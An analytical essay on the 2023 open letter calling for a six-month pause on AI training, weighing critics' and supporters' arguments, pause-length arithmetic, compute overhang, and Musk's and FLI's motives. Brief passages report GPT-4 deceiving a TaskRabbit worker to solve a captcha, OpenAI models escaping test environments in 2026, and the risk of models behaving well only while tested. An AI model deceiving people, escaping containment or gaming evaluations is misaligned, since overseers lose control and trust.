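The comparison with Facebook works well for harms that appear only after millions of people have used something for years. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006, and nobody could have measured its effect on teenagers or elections before then. The comparison works less well for dangers that researchers can test for in a laboratory, such as a model's ability to break into computers. It also weakens the claim that a pause would be costly, because the world would not be noticeably poorer if Facebook had developed six months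 later.

The talent drain also depends on how long the pause lasts. During a six-month halt to the largest training runs, engineers could still have collected data, refined existing models and built products. During a pause of several years, researchers who wanted to train bigger models would have to go elsewhere to do it, and those who left would probably be the least worried about safety.

AI became a political issue even without a pause. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier revived Cowen's objection, arguing that limits on computing power would not give safety work more time and would let politicians ration progress. A pause in 2023 might have brought politicians in sooner. The prediction itself remains untested, since the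 letter "got nowhere," as Cowen (2024) put it in *The death of the AI safety movement?*

### Mowshowitz's reply to Cowen

Zvi Mowshowitz answered Cowen on his blog, thezvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He supported the letter, although he expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of AI. He valued the practice it would give companies in cooperating. He thought it unreasonable to expect a two-page letter to include an analysis of political economy, and compared Cowen to someone who refuses to call for a ceasefire until both sides have agreed on their future trade. He also argued that if good regulation would take a long time, that was a reason to start sooner.

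The ceasefire comparison supports Cowen's objection more than Mowshowitz intended. The commanders who signed the Korean armistice in 1953 expected it to last only until a final peace settlement, but it is still in force. Few people regret that, however, because the alternative was more war. Similarly, whether a permanent pause would be a disaster depends on how dangerous the next models would have been.

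Mowshowitz also complained that Cowen treated the pause as a government programme. The idea, he said, was for the laboratories to agree among themselves, and at most four could train anything above GPT-4 in the next six months. He did not address the letter's fallback, a government moratorium, which would be harder to end. A company can restart whenever it likes, as OpenAI did after eleven days in the autumn of 2026, while a law usually stays in force until legislators repeal it, unless they wrote in an expiry date. Cowen's fear is therefore much more plausible for the moratorium than for the voluntary pause.

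### The Bloomberg editors and the $15 trillion

Bloomberg Opinion wrote that if a brief and partial moratorium made people think seriously about AI safety, it was "hard to see much harm." But its editors expected a pause to grow into a general opposition to progress, and they saw the letter's call for new regulators, auditors and institutions as a sign of this. They called its demand for confidence in AI systems before they are developed "a formula for outright stagnation." They argued that America led the world in digital technology partly because it had not constrained the industry in advance.

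The editors also denied that AI companies were in an out-of-control race. They argued that consumer protection law and tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, already applied to these companies, and that the companies had every incentive to make safe products. They wanted governments to fund research into AI's risks, publish guidance on good practice and watch for new threats.

Lawsuits are a reasonable way to deal with modest harms whose cause is clear, but they are much less useful against very large ones. A company worth $100 billion can't pay for a $10 trillion disaster, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to prevent that disaster than to prevent one costing $100 billion. Courts also act only after the harm, which is too late if the harm is the "loss of control of our civilization" that the editors quoted from the letter.

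On the cost of delay, the editors wrote that AI might be adding more than $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The reprint of their editorial gives no source, but the number closely matches an estimate by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. Its *Sizing the prize* put AI's contribution at up to $15.7 trillion in 2030, measured in 2016 prices. About $6.6 trillion of this would come from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from people buying more as products improved. PwC had announced the estimate in *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements* in July 2017, more than five years before GPT-4.

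PwC's estimate covers AI of every kind, not just the largest language models. PwC also expected the biggest boost in China, at 26 percent of GDP, compared with 14.5 percent in North America. An American pause on the biggest training runs would have put only part of the projected gain at risk.

Even the full figure implies a small cost for a short pause. If AI's contribution grew in a straight line from zero in 2017 to $15.7 trillion in 2030, it would rise by about $1.2 trillion a year. Delaying all of that growth by six months would leave the world about $0.6 trillion poorer in 2030, roughly half a percent of the output PwC projected. If AI's contribution instead stopped growing for ten years from 2023, the loss in 2030 would be about $8.5 trillion. The editors' number is therefore a good argument against a long pause but does very little to support their case against the six-month pause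 in the letter.

A six-month pause would be expensive only if AI were about to change the economy far more than PwC expected. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, on the grounds that AI will eventually drive most other progress. It cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. If growth rose from 3 to 30 percent a year and a pause delayed that change by six months, output would then stay about 11 percent lower for as long as the fast growth lasted. But AI that powerful would be much more dangerous if it went wrong, so anyone who believes the forecast also has a stronger reason for caution.

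### How long a six-month pause would last on average

Since the editors saw little harm in six months, their case depends on how likely the pause was to grow and how long it would then last. Call the chance that it grows p, and the length of the longer pause L months. The expected delay is the average of the two lengths, weighted by how likely each one is:

(1 − p) × 6 + p × L

If a six-month pause has a 20 percent chance of lasting ten years instead, the expected delay is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 120, or 28.8 months. The ten-year pause contributes 24 of those months even though it probably won't happen. The table gives the expected delay in months for other assumptions.

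| Chance that the pause grows | It grows to 2 years | It grows to 10 years | It grows to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 6.9 | 11.7 | 23.7 |
| 20 percent | 9.6 | 28.8 | 76.8 |
| 50 percent | 15 | 63 | 183 |

Estimates of the pause's expected length run from seven months to 15 years, and the editors gave no figures to help choose between them. If the longer pause lasts ten years, each extra percentage point in its probability adds 1.14 months to the expected length. Whether a reader finds the letter alarming or harmless will depend on how much they trust politicians to give up a power on schedule.

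This calculation also attributes to the pause every long moratorium that might follow it, including those that would have happened anyway. Suppose there was already a 15 percent chance of a ten-year moratorium, and a six-month pause would raise it to 20 percent. The expected delay without the pause is 0.15 × 120, or 18 months, so the pause adds 10.8 months rather than 28.8. The pause could also reduce the expected delay. Governments often impose their harshest rules after an accident, and a pause that prevented one might prevent the ban that would have followed.

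A longer pause might also be worth having, since politicians would be more likely to extend it if researchers had found something alarming. The editors' argument is strongest against a pause that continues after the reasons for it have gone, whether out of habit or because some group benefits from it.

### Which pauses ended

Nobody can calculate the right value of p, but earlier halts show that Cowen's fear was reasonable. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on its plan to keep old reactors running for longer. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor in the country, and the last three shut down in April 2023. This closely matches what Cowen feared, although many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades before the moratorium.

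The signatories' examples also support his argument. Of the four practices that the letter says society has halted, human cloning and heritable changes to human genes are still illegal in many countries, and almost nobody wants to revive eugenics. The American government's pause on funding some gain-of-function research, which began in 2014, lasted about three years. The precedents show, as the signatories intended, that people can stop a technology, but they are poor evidence that people can stop one for only six months.

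In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered a better precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA. Some worried about making a dangerous microbe by accident. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals.

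The halt was voluntary and lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. The rules required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed riskier, and still prohibited a few. FLI credited the conference with the huge progress in biotechnology that followed. That claim is hard to prove, but the conference clearly didn't prevent the progress.

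Asilomar is the best evidence against Cowen, because it shows that experts can halt their own work for a few months, write rules and start again. But the biologists had advantages over the AI companies. Most of them worked at universities on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules, and they were not competing for customers. They had put off particular experiments rather than everything above a certain size. They also had a meeting to decide how the halt should end. The signatories wanted a pause of "at least" six months, with no maximum, and FLI accepted that the work they had in mind would "undoubtedly" take longer.

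A later request by the Future of Life Institute supports the editors' prediction that the demand would grow. More than 134,000 people have signed its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. They want to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. This is narrower than the 2023 letter in one respect, since superintelligence is far beyond a model slightly better than GPT-4. But the institute went from asking for a six-month pause to asking for an open-ended ban in two and a half years, and no pause took place in between.

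### Whether the letter demanded certainty

The letter asks for confidence that the effects of powerful systems will be positive, which most people would take to mean positive on balance, and that the risks will be manageable, so it accepts some risk. The editors overstated this demand when they objected that nobody can ever be "fully confident" that a technology will "only" have positive effects. The sentence they criticized doesn't contain the word "fully," and its "only" limits when companies should develop powerful systems, not what effects those systems may have. Bailey overstated the demand in the same way when he called it a requirement for nearly perfect foresight.

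But another part of the letter is closer to what they described. The signatories wanted safety protocols to make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Juries convict on that standard without being certain, but a prosecutor only has to prove that one past event happened. An AI developer would have to prove that its system would cause no serious harm in the future, wherever people used it. A company could realistically pass the milder test in the letter's footnote, that systems should not pose an unreasonable risk.

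Mowshowitz, who wanted people to sign the letter, agreed with the critics on this point. His biggest worry about the letter was that its burden of proof was "not so far from a de facto ban." He thought the American regulators of medicines and nuclear power had demanded too much proof, and that the letter would demand even more. He would have asked developers to be certain that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish risk assessments before releasing it. His test requires certainty where the letter requires developers to be "confident," but it covers far less. A company would not have to show that its model was good for employment or public debate, as it might under the letter.

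The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked, much as Cowen had, when anyone would know that it was safe to resume and why the same caution wouldn't apply forever. Mowshowitz called this a very good question. He would accept robust checks showing that a model was nowhere near dangerously capable.

Such checks can give measurable confidence about ordinary faults. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. After 3,000 clean tests, it probably fails less than once in a thousand uses. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes three million clean tests. These estimates hold only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

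A regulator could write a restart rule for false medical advice or leaked passwords. It would be much harder to write one for the dangers that most worried supporters of a pause, such as a disaster that might happen once or a model that behaved well only while someone was testing it. Cowen's question about proof is therefore hardest to answer for those dangers, and FLI's later phrase, "broad scientific consensus," leaves open what evidence should convince scientists.

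### Trial and error

Bailey made the most complete argument for letting developers carry on and learn from their mistakes. He argued that people are terrible at foresight, so they gain knowledge by trying things. His first column listed both optimistic and pessimistic predictions that had failed: colonies on the Moon in the 1970s, mass unemployment caused by microelectronics, and ten million driverless cars on American roads.

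Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, focused on past predictions of catastrophe. The philosopher Bertrand Russell told Playboy in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against the human race surviving the century. Five years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 the head of the Smithsonian Institution expected three quarters of animal species to be extinct by 2000.

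This record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to write about it, so every such prediction that anyone can list must have failed. Survival also doesn't prove that the danger was small. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, a reply to an earlier post, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness, recalled that stray geese had nearly triggered nuclear warning systems early in the Cold War. Russell's odds may have been far too gloomy, but he was right to worry about nuclear war. If forecasts are as unreliable as Bailey believed, the $15 trillion forecast deserves as little trust as the forecasts of extinction.

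Bailey held up OpenAI as a model of sensible development. He quoted Sam Altman's plan to release weaker versions of the technology first and learn from them, to minimise situations in which there is only "one shot to get it right." Bailey called this the usual way humans gain new knowledge. But Altman spoke only of minimising such situations, which implies that some might still arise. Releasing weaker models helps only if their faults are a good guide to those of stronger models, and if the company slows down when it finds a problem it can't fix.

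Aschenbrenner considered errors that nobody can undo. He expected artificial general intelligence to be the most powerful weapon ever made, because it would be like having 100 million of the world's best researchers to help build a bioweapon. He argued that people want to be very sure of their control over nuclear weapons, and he compared AI to a launch system that its own engineers doubted, because researchers had no convincing plan for controlling systems more capable than themselves. He was optimistic that they would find one, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 20 years at about 5 percent.

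Trial and error works well as long as people can try again after a failure. If each new generation of models had a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, there would be an 18 percent chance of at least one disaster in 20 generations, and whatever people learned from it would come too late. So far, events have supported Bailey's view. OpenAI's models got out of their test environments twice in 2026, and both times the company stopped, repaired its security and continued. But those models were not powerful enough to do the lasting damage that Aschenbrenner feared from later ones.

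Bailey also quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who asked why anyone would design controls before knowing how future AI would fail. This is a fair criticism of the long list of institutions that the letter's signatories wanted built very quickly. It is a weaker objection to the pause itself, because developers can temporarily stop building larger systems without knowing how those systems would fail.

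### Compute overhang

Some of the people who took the danger most seriously thought the pause would add very little safety. Aschenbrenner argued that even if everyone agreed to stop for six months, companies would spend the time preparing their computers and algorithms for a bigger training run afterwards. He therefore thought the pause would achieve much less than slowing progress by six months would. He recommended the researcher Matthew Barnett's discussion of the problem.

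Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available to a leading laboratory doubles every six months. Without a pause, the laboratory trains a series of models, each somewhat larger than the last, and can study every one of them before going further. During a pause it trains nothing larger, but the new chips keep arriving. When a pause of P months ends, its next model can be larger than its last by a factor of:

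2^(P/6)

The factor is 2 for a six-month pause and 16 for a two-year pause. The laboratory is then almost where it would have been without the pause, but it has skipped the models in between and any warnings people might have got from them.

A factor of two is not much to worry about, given that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a factor of about 71. Mowshowitz thought overhang was a real problem for long pauses but not for this one. He suggested that if OpenAI trained GPT-5 six months later, the model might be better by almost six months' worth of progress, so OpenAI would lose very little by waiting. If he was right, the pause would do much less harm than the columnists feared, but it would also delay powerful AI by much less than its supporters hoped.

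The formula exaggerates the problem for very long pauses. Over ten years it gives a factor of about a million, but a company that wasn't allowed to train on new chips would buy only what it needed to run its existing models. Overhang could still make a pause harder to end, because the possible jump when it was lifted would grow with its length, making officials more nervous about lifting it. They could avoid this by raising the limit in small steps, but the letter doesn't mention doing so.

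Halting data centre construction, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2026, would prevent most of the overhang because companies would have nowhere to put the extra chips. But it would be more expensive, because its effects would continue long after Congress ended it. A laboratory can restart a training run in days, whereas a data centre takes a year or more to build.

### Saving the pause for later

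Aschenbrenner opposed the 2023 pause partly because he thought the world might need one later. He wrote that a critical moment could come when testers found credible evidence of imminent catastrophe, or when AI caused something comparable to the attacks of 11 September 2001. By then more people would be working on how to control AI, and they would have better models to help them. He argued that existing models were not catastrophically dangerous, so pausing over them risked "crying wolf." He also thought many ways of slowing AI would work only once, because America could not give up its lead over rivals a second time.

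In the meantime he wanted a large, well-funded effort to solve the control problem, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. Laboratories would let independent auditors test their models, and would not release one that could cause catastrophic damage until it had passed safety checks. These measures are less costly than a pause, and nobody has to decide when to end them. But testing a model before its release can't protect anyone if it escapes during training.

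His argument about timing can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose 300 researchers are working on the control of AI now and 3,000 will be in a few years. A six-month pause would give them 1,800 months of work now and 18,000 later, so the later pause is worth ten times as much. But it might never happen, because people would have to recognise the right moment and then agree to stop. Waiting is therefore better than pausing now only if the chance that they would do both is more than 10 percent.

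Mowshowitz thought the chance was low. He did not expect anyone to know when the world was one step away from dangerous AI. He agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that companies hoping to cooperate later should start immediately, even if it seemed too early. He thought an early pause would make a later one more likely, because the companies would have learned that they could trust one another. Aschenbrenner believed it would make a later one less likely, because people would stop listening to warnings. Neither had much evidence, and the answer probably depends on whether the early pause ended on time and achieved something visible.

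More recent critics doubt that there is any good time to pause. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, worried about AI being developed in a future where industry no longer needed governments and the free world had lost its lead in infrastructure. He preferred to make improvements within the current course. This is a sensible warning that a pause could leave the world worse off than before, but it assumes that the current course leaves enough time for small improvements to work.

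OpenAI's halt in August 2026, which followed warning signs in a particular model, was closer to Aschenbrenner's plan than to the letter's. OpenAI did not need a practice run in 2023 to do this. But its competitors did not stop at the same time, and Mowshowitz had wanted the companies to practise stopping together.

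## Whether the signatories had hidden motives

Some critics suspected that the signatories Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, then head of the British company Stability AI, wanted a pause so they could catch up with OpenAI. They also questioned the independence of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had received money from Musk. Others complained that the letter advertised AI by exaggerating its power, or that FLI's concern for the distant future distracted people from the harm AI was already doing.

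### Musk's interest in a pause

Robert Skidelsky wrote that ChatGPT had caused panic among former evangelists for AI, and he compared Musk to Victor Frankenstein, whose creation turns on him. He noted that Musk was reportedly already working on a competitor to OpenAI, and asked whether such people were sincere or "merely jockeying for position."

Elon Musk's OpenAI competitor, xAI, launched publicly in July 2023. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told Fortune (2023) that he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a call for a six-month pause while trying to speed up one's own work. Hoffman had an interest too, as a former OpenAI board member and a co-founder of Inflection AI, another competitor.

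The dates support part of the accusation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk co-founds OpenAI and gives $10 million to FLI |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI |
| 9 March 2023 | Musk incorporates xAI |
| 29 March 2023 | The letter becomes widely known, with Musk's signature |
| 16 June 2023 | Musk says he never thought anyone would agree to the pause |
| 12 July 2023 | xAI launches publicly |

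Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years as a non-profit. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, wrote that Musk left citing a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was also developing AI. According to Skidelsky, Musk left after failing to take over OpenAI. Both accounts may be true, and the second would give him a personal grievance as well as a commercial interest.

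At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission, OpenAI's lawyer asked him why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to The Verge's running report, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The Verge wrote that Musk signed shortly before xAI was incorporated, but xAI's filing is dated 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter.

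Musk's answer misses the point because a non-binding letter can work only by persuading people, and it does that in large part through its famous signatories. Readers had good reason to want to know that the most famous one had just founded an AI company.

Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues (2026) reported that Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI, called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks his side wanted to discuss. But she kept the dangers of AI out of the trial. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict does not show why Musk signed the letter, because the case was about OpenAI's alleged promises to remain a non-profit.

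A pause would have suited xAI, which had not yet trained a model and could have spent the six months hiring engineers, buying chips and working up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI waited. Musk launched xAI 15 weeks after the letter became widely known, when a six-month pause would have been a little over half finished.

*Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk told VivaTech, a technology conference in France, that he had not expected a pause but had wanted to state for the record that he thought people should pause. If he expected no pause, he can't have signed to get a six-month head start. But he said this after the request had failed, when it was easy to claim he had expected that. He could also have signed because he wanted the public to think OpenAI was reckless, even if he expected no pause.

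Signing the letter and then competing isn't necessarily hypocritical. Someone who sincerely wanted everybody to pause but expected nobody to would still have had a reason to build a competitor, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A public promise to keep xAI below GPT-4's level for as long as the others paused would have been better evidence of Musk's sincerity than his signature, and he would have given up little by making it.

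Max Tegmark, FLI's president, called it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition. He told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company." This is a good answer to the claim that Musk designed the letter for his own benefit, but it doesn't explain why Musk signed it.

Tegmark came closer to an explanation in his September 2023 interview with Semafor, although he was describing AI companies in general and did not name Musk. He compared them to drivers speeding towards a cliff in thick fog, with a lot of money just over the edge. He said many of them imagine that the technology will give them enough power to turn around and stop everyone behind them. That would explain why someone who fears AI might build it anyway, but it isn't a reason to trust that person with it.

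The case against Mostaque is weaker. He ran Stability AI, best known for Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In May 2023 Fortune (2023) observed that the company was "racing ahead" with new products after he had signed the letter. But the letter asked only for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, not in developing products. If he hoped to overtake OpenAI, he failed. Fortune (2024) reported that he resigned in March 2024 after quarrels with investors and the departure of many senior staff. He said he would work on the concentration of power in AI.

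If wanting to catch up with OpenAI were enough to make people sign, more of its competitors would have signed. Google, Meta and Anthropic were all behind OpenAI in March 2023, and a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have given them time too, but none of their executives signed. Google may have expected to overtake OpenAI without a pause. Three DeepMind research scientists did sign, although the pause would have applied to their employer.

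### Who paid for the institute

On 31 March 2023 Reuters described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor" in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Skidelsky wrote, accurately, that Musk partly funded FLI.

Musk made his $10 million gift in 2015, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. FLI says he provided the seed money for a programme of AI safety research grants shortly after its founding. That made him very important to the institute in its early years. But in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch, a website about the funding of advocacy groups. Musk's gift was about 1.5 percent of the two gifts combined.

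A large cryptocurrency holding can lose much of its value before the owner sells it, but even a tenth of the stated amount of Buterin's donation would have been more than six times Musk's gift. By the time of the letter, FLI could pay its staff without Musk. It reported only $624,714 of income for 2023, $600,000 of it from one person, and covered the rest of its costs mostly from Buterin's donation.

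The Future of Life Institute says on its *Finances* web page that Buterin is its largest donor "by far" and has no role in its decisions. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, does have a role, as one of five directors. The institute now refuses money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and names Musk's SpaceXAI as one of them. These are the institute's own statements about its independence, but the sums involved make it unlikely that it needed to please Musk in 2023.

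Musk and FLI might also have agreed about AI before he gave it any money. FLI's purpose was to prevent disasters caused by powerful technology, and it later warned of such a disaster. The 2015 gift also counts against Skidelsky's suggestion that ChatGPT had suddenly frightened the evangelists, since Musk was funding AI safety research seven years before ChatGPT existed.

### Whether the letter advertised AI

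The linguist Emily Bender supported some of the letter's requests but called it "unhinged A.I. hype" that helped AI companies sell their technology. Meyer quoted her alongside Jürgen Geuter, a German technology critic who thought the letter's backers had read too much science fiction and too little about political economy. Margaret Mitchell, who previously oversaw ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted a narrative that benefited FLI's supporters.

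Bender's complaint that the letter advertises AI has difficulty as a theory of motive, because the companies with products to sell were the ones FLI was asking to stop, and their leaders did not sign. It works better as a description of the letter's effect. Customers may be impressed by a technology that frightens a thousand experts, even if no one intended the letter as advertising.

In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, argued that believers in AGI promoted it as humanity's saviour, billionaires funded it, companies started building what they took to be its forerunners, and the believers then panicked at the speed of progress. Musk's record fits this account quite well, since he co-founded OpenAI and funded research into AI's dangers in the same year. But the signatories could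 be right about those dangers even if some of them helped create them.

The Future of Life Institute admitted in its FAQ that it might be wrong about AGI. It said it knew of no natural law that made AGI impossible, so it assumed AGI could arrive sooner than many expected. It also gave sceptics some reasons to worry about AI short of AGI. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model meant for designing medicines could propose new biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented how GPT-4 could trick a TaskRabbit worker into solving a captcha, a test websites use to block bots.

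Bender also objected to the phrase "digital minds," because nobody had built one or was building one. Popular Science added that language models cannot be self-aware. FLI's argument doesn't require them to be, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it is aware of anything. FLI had written in 2022 that the danger came from AI's competence, not its consciousness, so "digital minds" was a poor choice of words.

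The critics had a stronger case about the letter's footnotes. The letter cites 12 pieces of research to support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. One is a paper by Bender, Mitchell and others on the dangers of large language models. Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Timnit Gebru then criticized the letter. Tegmark replied that a citation meant only that the person cited endorsed that sentence. But the paper was about harms such as the concentration of power and damage to the environment, and did not warn of AI becoming too powerful. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cites, stood by its contents.

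### Longtermism and present harms

Bender and Geuter were suspicious of the letter because it came from FLI, which they associated with longtermism. Longtermists believe that people alive today have a very strong duty to protect future generations, who may vastly outnumber them. They consider preventing human extinction enormously important because extinction would also prevent all those future lives. Popular Science reported that critics traced longtermism's roots to the eugenics movement. That history wouldn't show that the signatories were wrong about AI, and they had cited eugenics as something society was right to stop.

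People can fear extinction without being longtermists. If an AI system had a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, without counting anyone born later. Longtermism makes the danger more important, but the disagreement with Bender is mostly about whether a 1 percent chance is realistic.

Mitchell's strongest point was that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have." Torres complained that the letter had nothing about social justice or the damage OpenAI had already done, and mentioned reports that Kenyan contractors had been paid very little for reviewing disturbing material to improve ChatGPT. The letter did omit those subjects, but the signatories warned that AI could flood the internet with propaganda, and they asked for watermarking, liability for harm and help with economic disruption.

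FLI supported laws against some present harms, which answers the charge that it didn't care about them. The letter may still have drawn journalists' and politicians' attention away from those harms, but the critics gave no measurements of this.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher cited in the letter, argued in her research that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. Her argument makes present and future harms harder to separate. If she is right, some threats to human survival come from systems much weaker than GPT-4's successors, and a pause on training would leave those threats in place.

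### What the early signatories said

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories why they had signed and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories with publicly available addresses, then added nearly every early signatory from MIT, hoping to get more replies. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26 percent. They spoke to 21 people, and the others answered in writing. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

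Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, doubted that any of them expected one. They disagreed more about whether a pause was desirable. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be particularly wise to step back and let everybody breathe. Several others thought a six-month pause was the wrong step, and Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

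Some people signed the letter despite largely disagreeing with it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line." Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both its request and its reasons were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

They signed anyway because they wanted to warn people, and all of them thought AI was advancing recklessly. Reiner hoped to give companies cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted regulators to act because he thought a thousand signatures alone would make no difference. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

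Most of the signatories worried about misinformation, fraud, people becoming attached to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, rather than the far future. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Winfield was angry about the treatment of outsourced content moderators in Kenya, a complaint very close to Torres's. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose greatest fear was extinction. He opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

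The study is the best evidence about the lesser-known signatories but has serious limits. Three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and MIT is overrepresented. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge the small sample and its selection bias, and they describe many of their results with phrases like "almost none" and "more than a few." One of the people they quote, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter.

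The timing of the interviews is another difficulty. Nearly all of the dated ones took place between 20 April and 8 May, when it was clear that no company was going to pause. Like Musk at VivaTech, some signatories may have remembered themselves as less hopeful than they had been. Anyone with a hidden motive would also be unlikely to reveal it to a student.

Even so, the answers make it hard to believe that commercial rivalry explains the whole list. They also suggest that the list could mislead readers, who would naturally assume that the hundreds of professors who signed wanted a pause. FLI said in its FAQ that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent," but this understates the disagreement of someone who disputed almost every line. The signatures are good evidence that many experts were worried about AI, but much weaker evidence that they thought a six-month pause was the right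 response.

### What a motive can show

Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose a disinterested expert has a 40 percent chance of signing a warning if the danger is serious and a 10 percent chance if it is not. The signature is four times as likely if the danger is serious, so a reader who initially put the chance of serious danger at 20 percent should now put it at 50 percent.

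Now suppose the owner of a rival company, who gains from the warning either way, would sign with a probability of 80 percent if the danger were serious and 70 percent if it were not. The same reader should raise their estimate that the danger is serious only from 20 percent to about 22. These numbers are invented, but they show that a selfish motive can make a signature almost worthless as evidence of the danger without making it evidence against the danger. The reader can ignore Musk's signature and still consider the others.

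However, the thousands of other signatures aren't fully independent of one another, since people sign partly because of who else has signed. Baeza-Yates told the students he expected the letter to have an impact because of its main signatories.

People can examine most of the case for a pause, including whether companies would obey it, whether China would catch up and whether it would ever end, without taking anyone's word or knowing anything about Musk. Aaronson took this approach in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, where he looked for consistent reasons. He disagreed with Yudkowsky's followers but found their position coherent. They believed that AI could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, and that six months was far too short but better than nothing. He was "deeply confused" by some of the letter's signatories. The interviews suggest that many of them were trying to attract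 attention and did not endorse the whole argument, which would explain his confusion.

Opponents of the pause had interests as well. Aidan Gomez, who called it "not plausibly implementable," ran the AI company Cohere. Tim Hwang, who told Meyer that it was hard to put the genie back in the bottle, ran FiscalNote, which was supplying data to ChatGPT. Meyer described the Center for Data Innovation, which wanted America to speed up, as reliably favourable to big technology companies. Anyone who rejects the letter because of Musk's interests should, to be consistent, reject these objections too, which would leave very few arguments on either side.

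Making a sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter. The question of motives came up again in September 2026, when Musk and other AI executives called for more attention to safety. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called the proposals of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that the company was slowing down. But Anthropic had disclosed that it had halted some training for several weeks. That sacrifice is some evidence that the company meant its warnings, although it also had its own security to protect. Musk sacrificed nothing by signing the letter in 2023, and the pause he asked for would have left xAI free to build its first model.

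## Whether the letter achieved nothing, as its critics predicted

No AI company announced a pause in response to the letter, and at least one trained a model larger than GPT-4 during the six months that followed. The columnists who called the request hopeless were right about that. The organisers later said they had not expected companies to stop and had mainly wanted a public debate. That debate happened, but it is hard to tell how much of it the letter caused, because ChatGPT had already been causing alarm for four months before the letter appeared.

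### What the laboratories did

Mollman (2023) reported on 31 March that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause when asked about the letter on the podcast Hard Fork. By May Google was training Gemini, whose largest version took more than twice as much compute to train as GPT-4. This is the clearest case of a company doing what the signatories had asked it not to do.

OpenAI may have kept to the letter's main term for six months without meaning to. On 13 April Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). OpenAI did not announce until May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The doubtful case is GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, because Epoch estimates that its compute was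 almost the same as GPT-4's.

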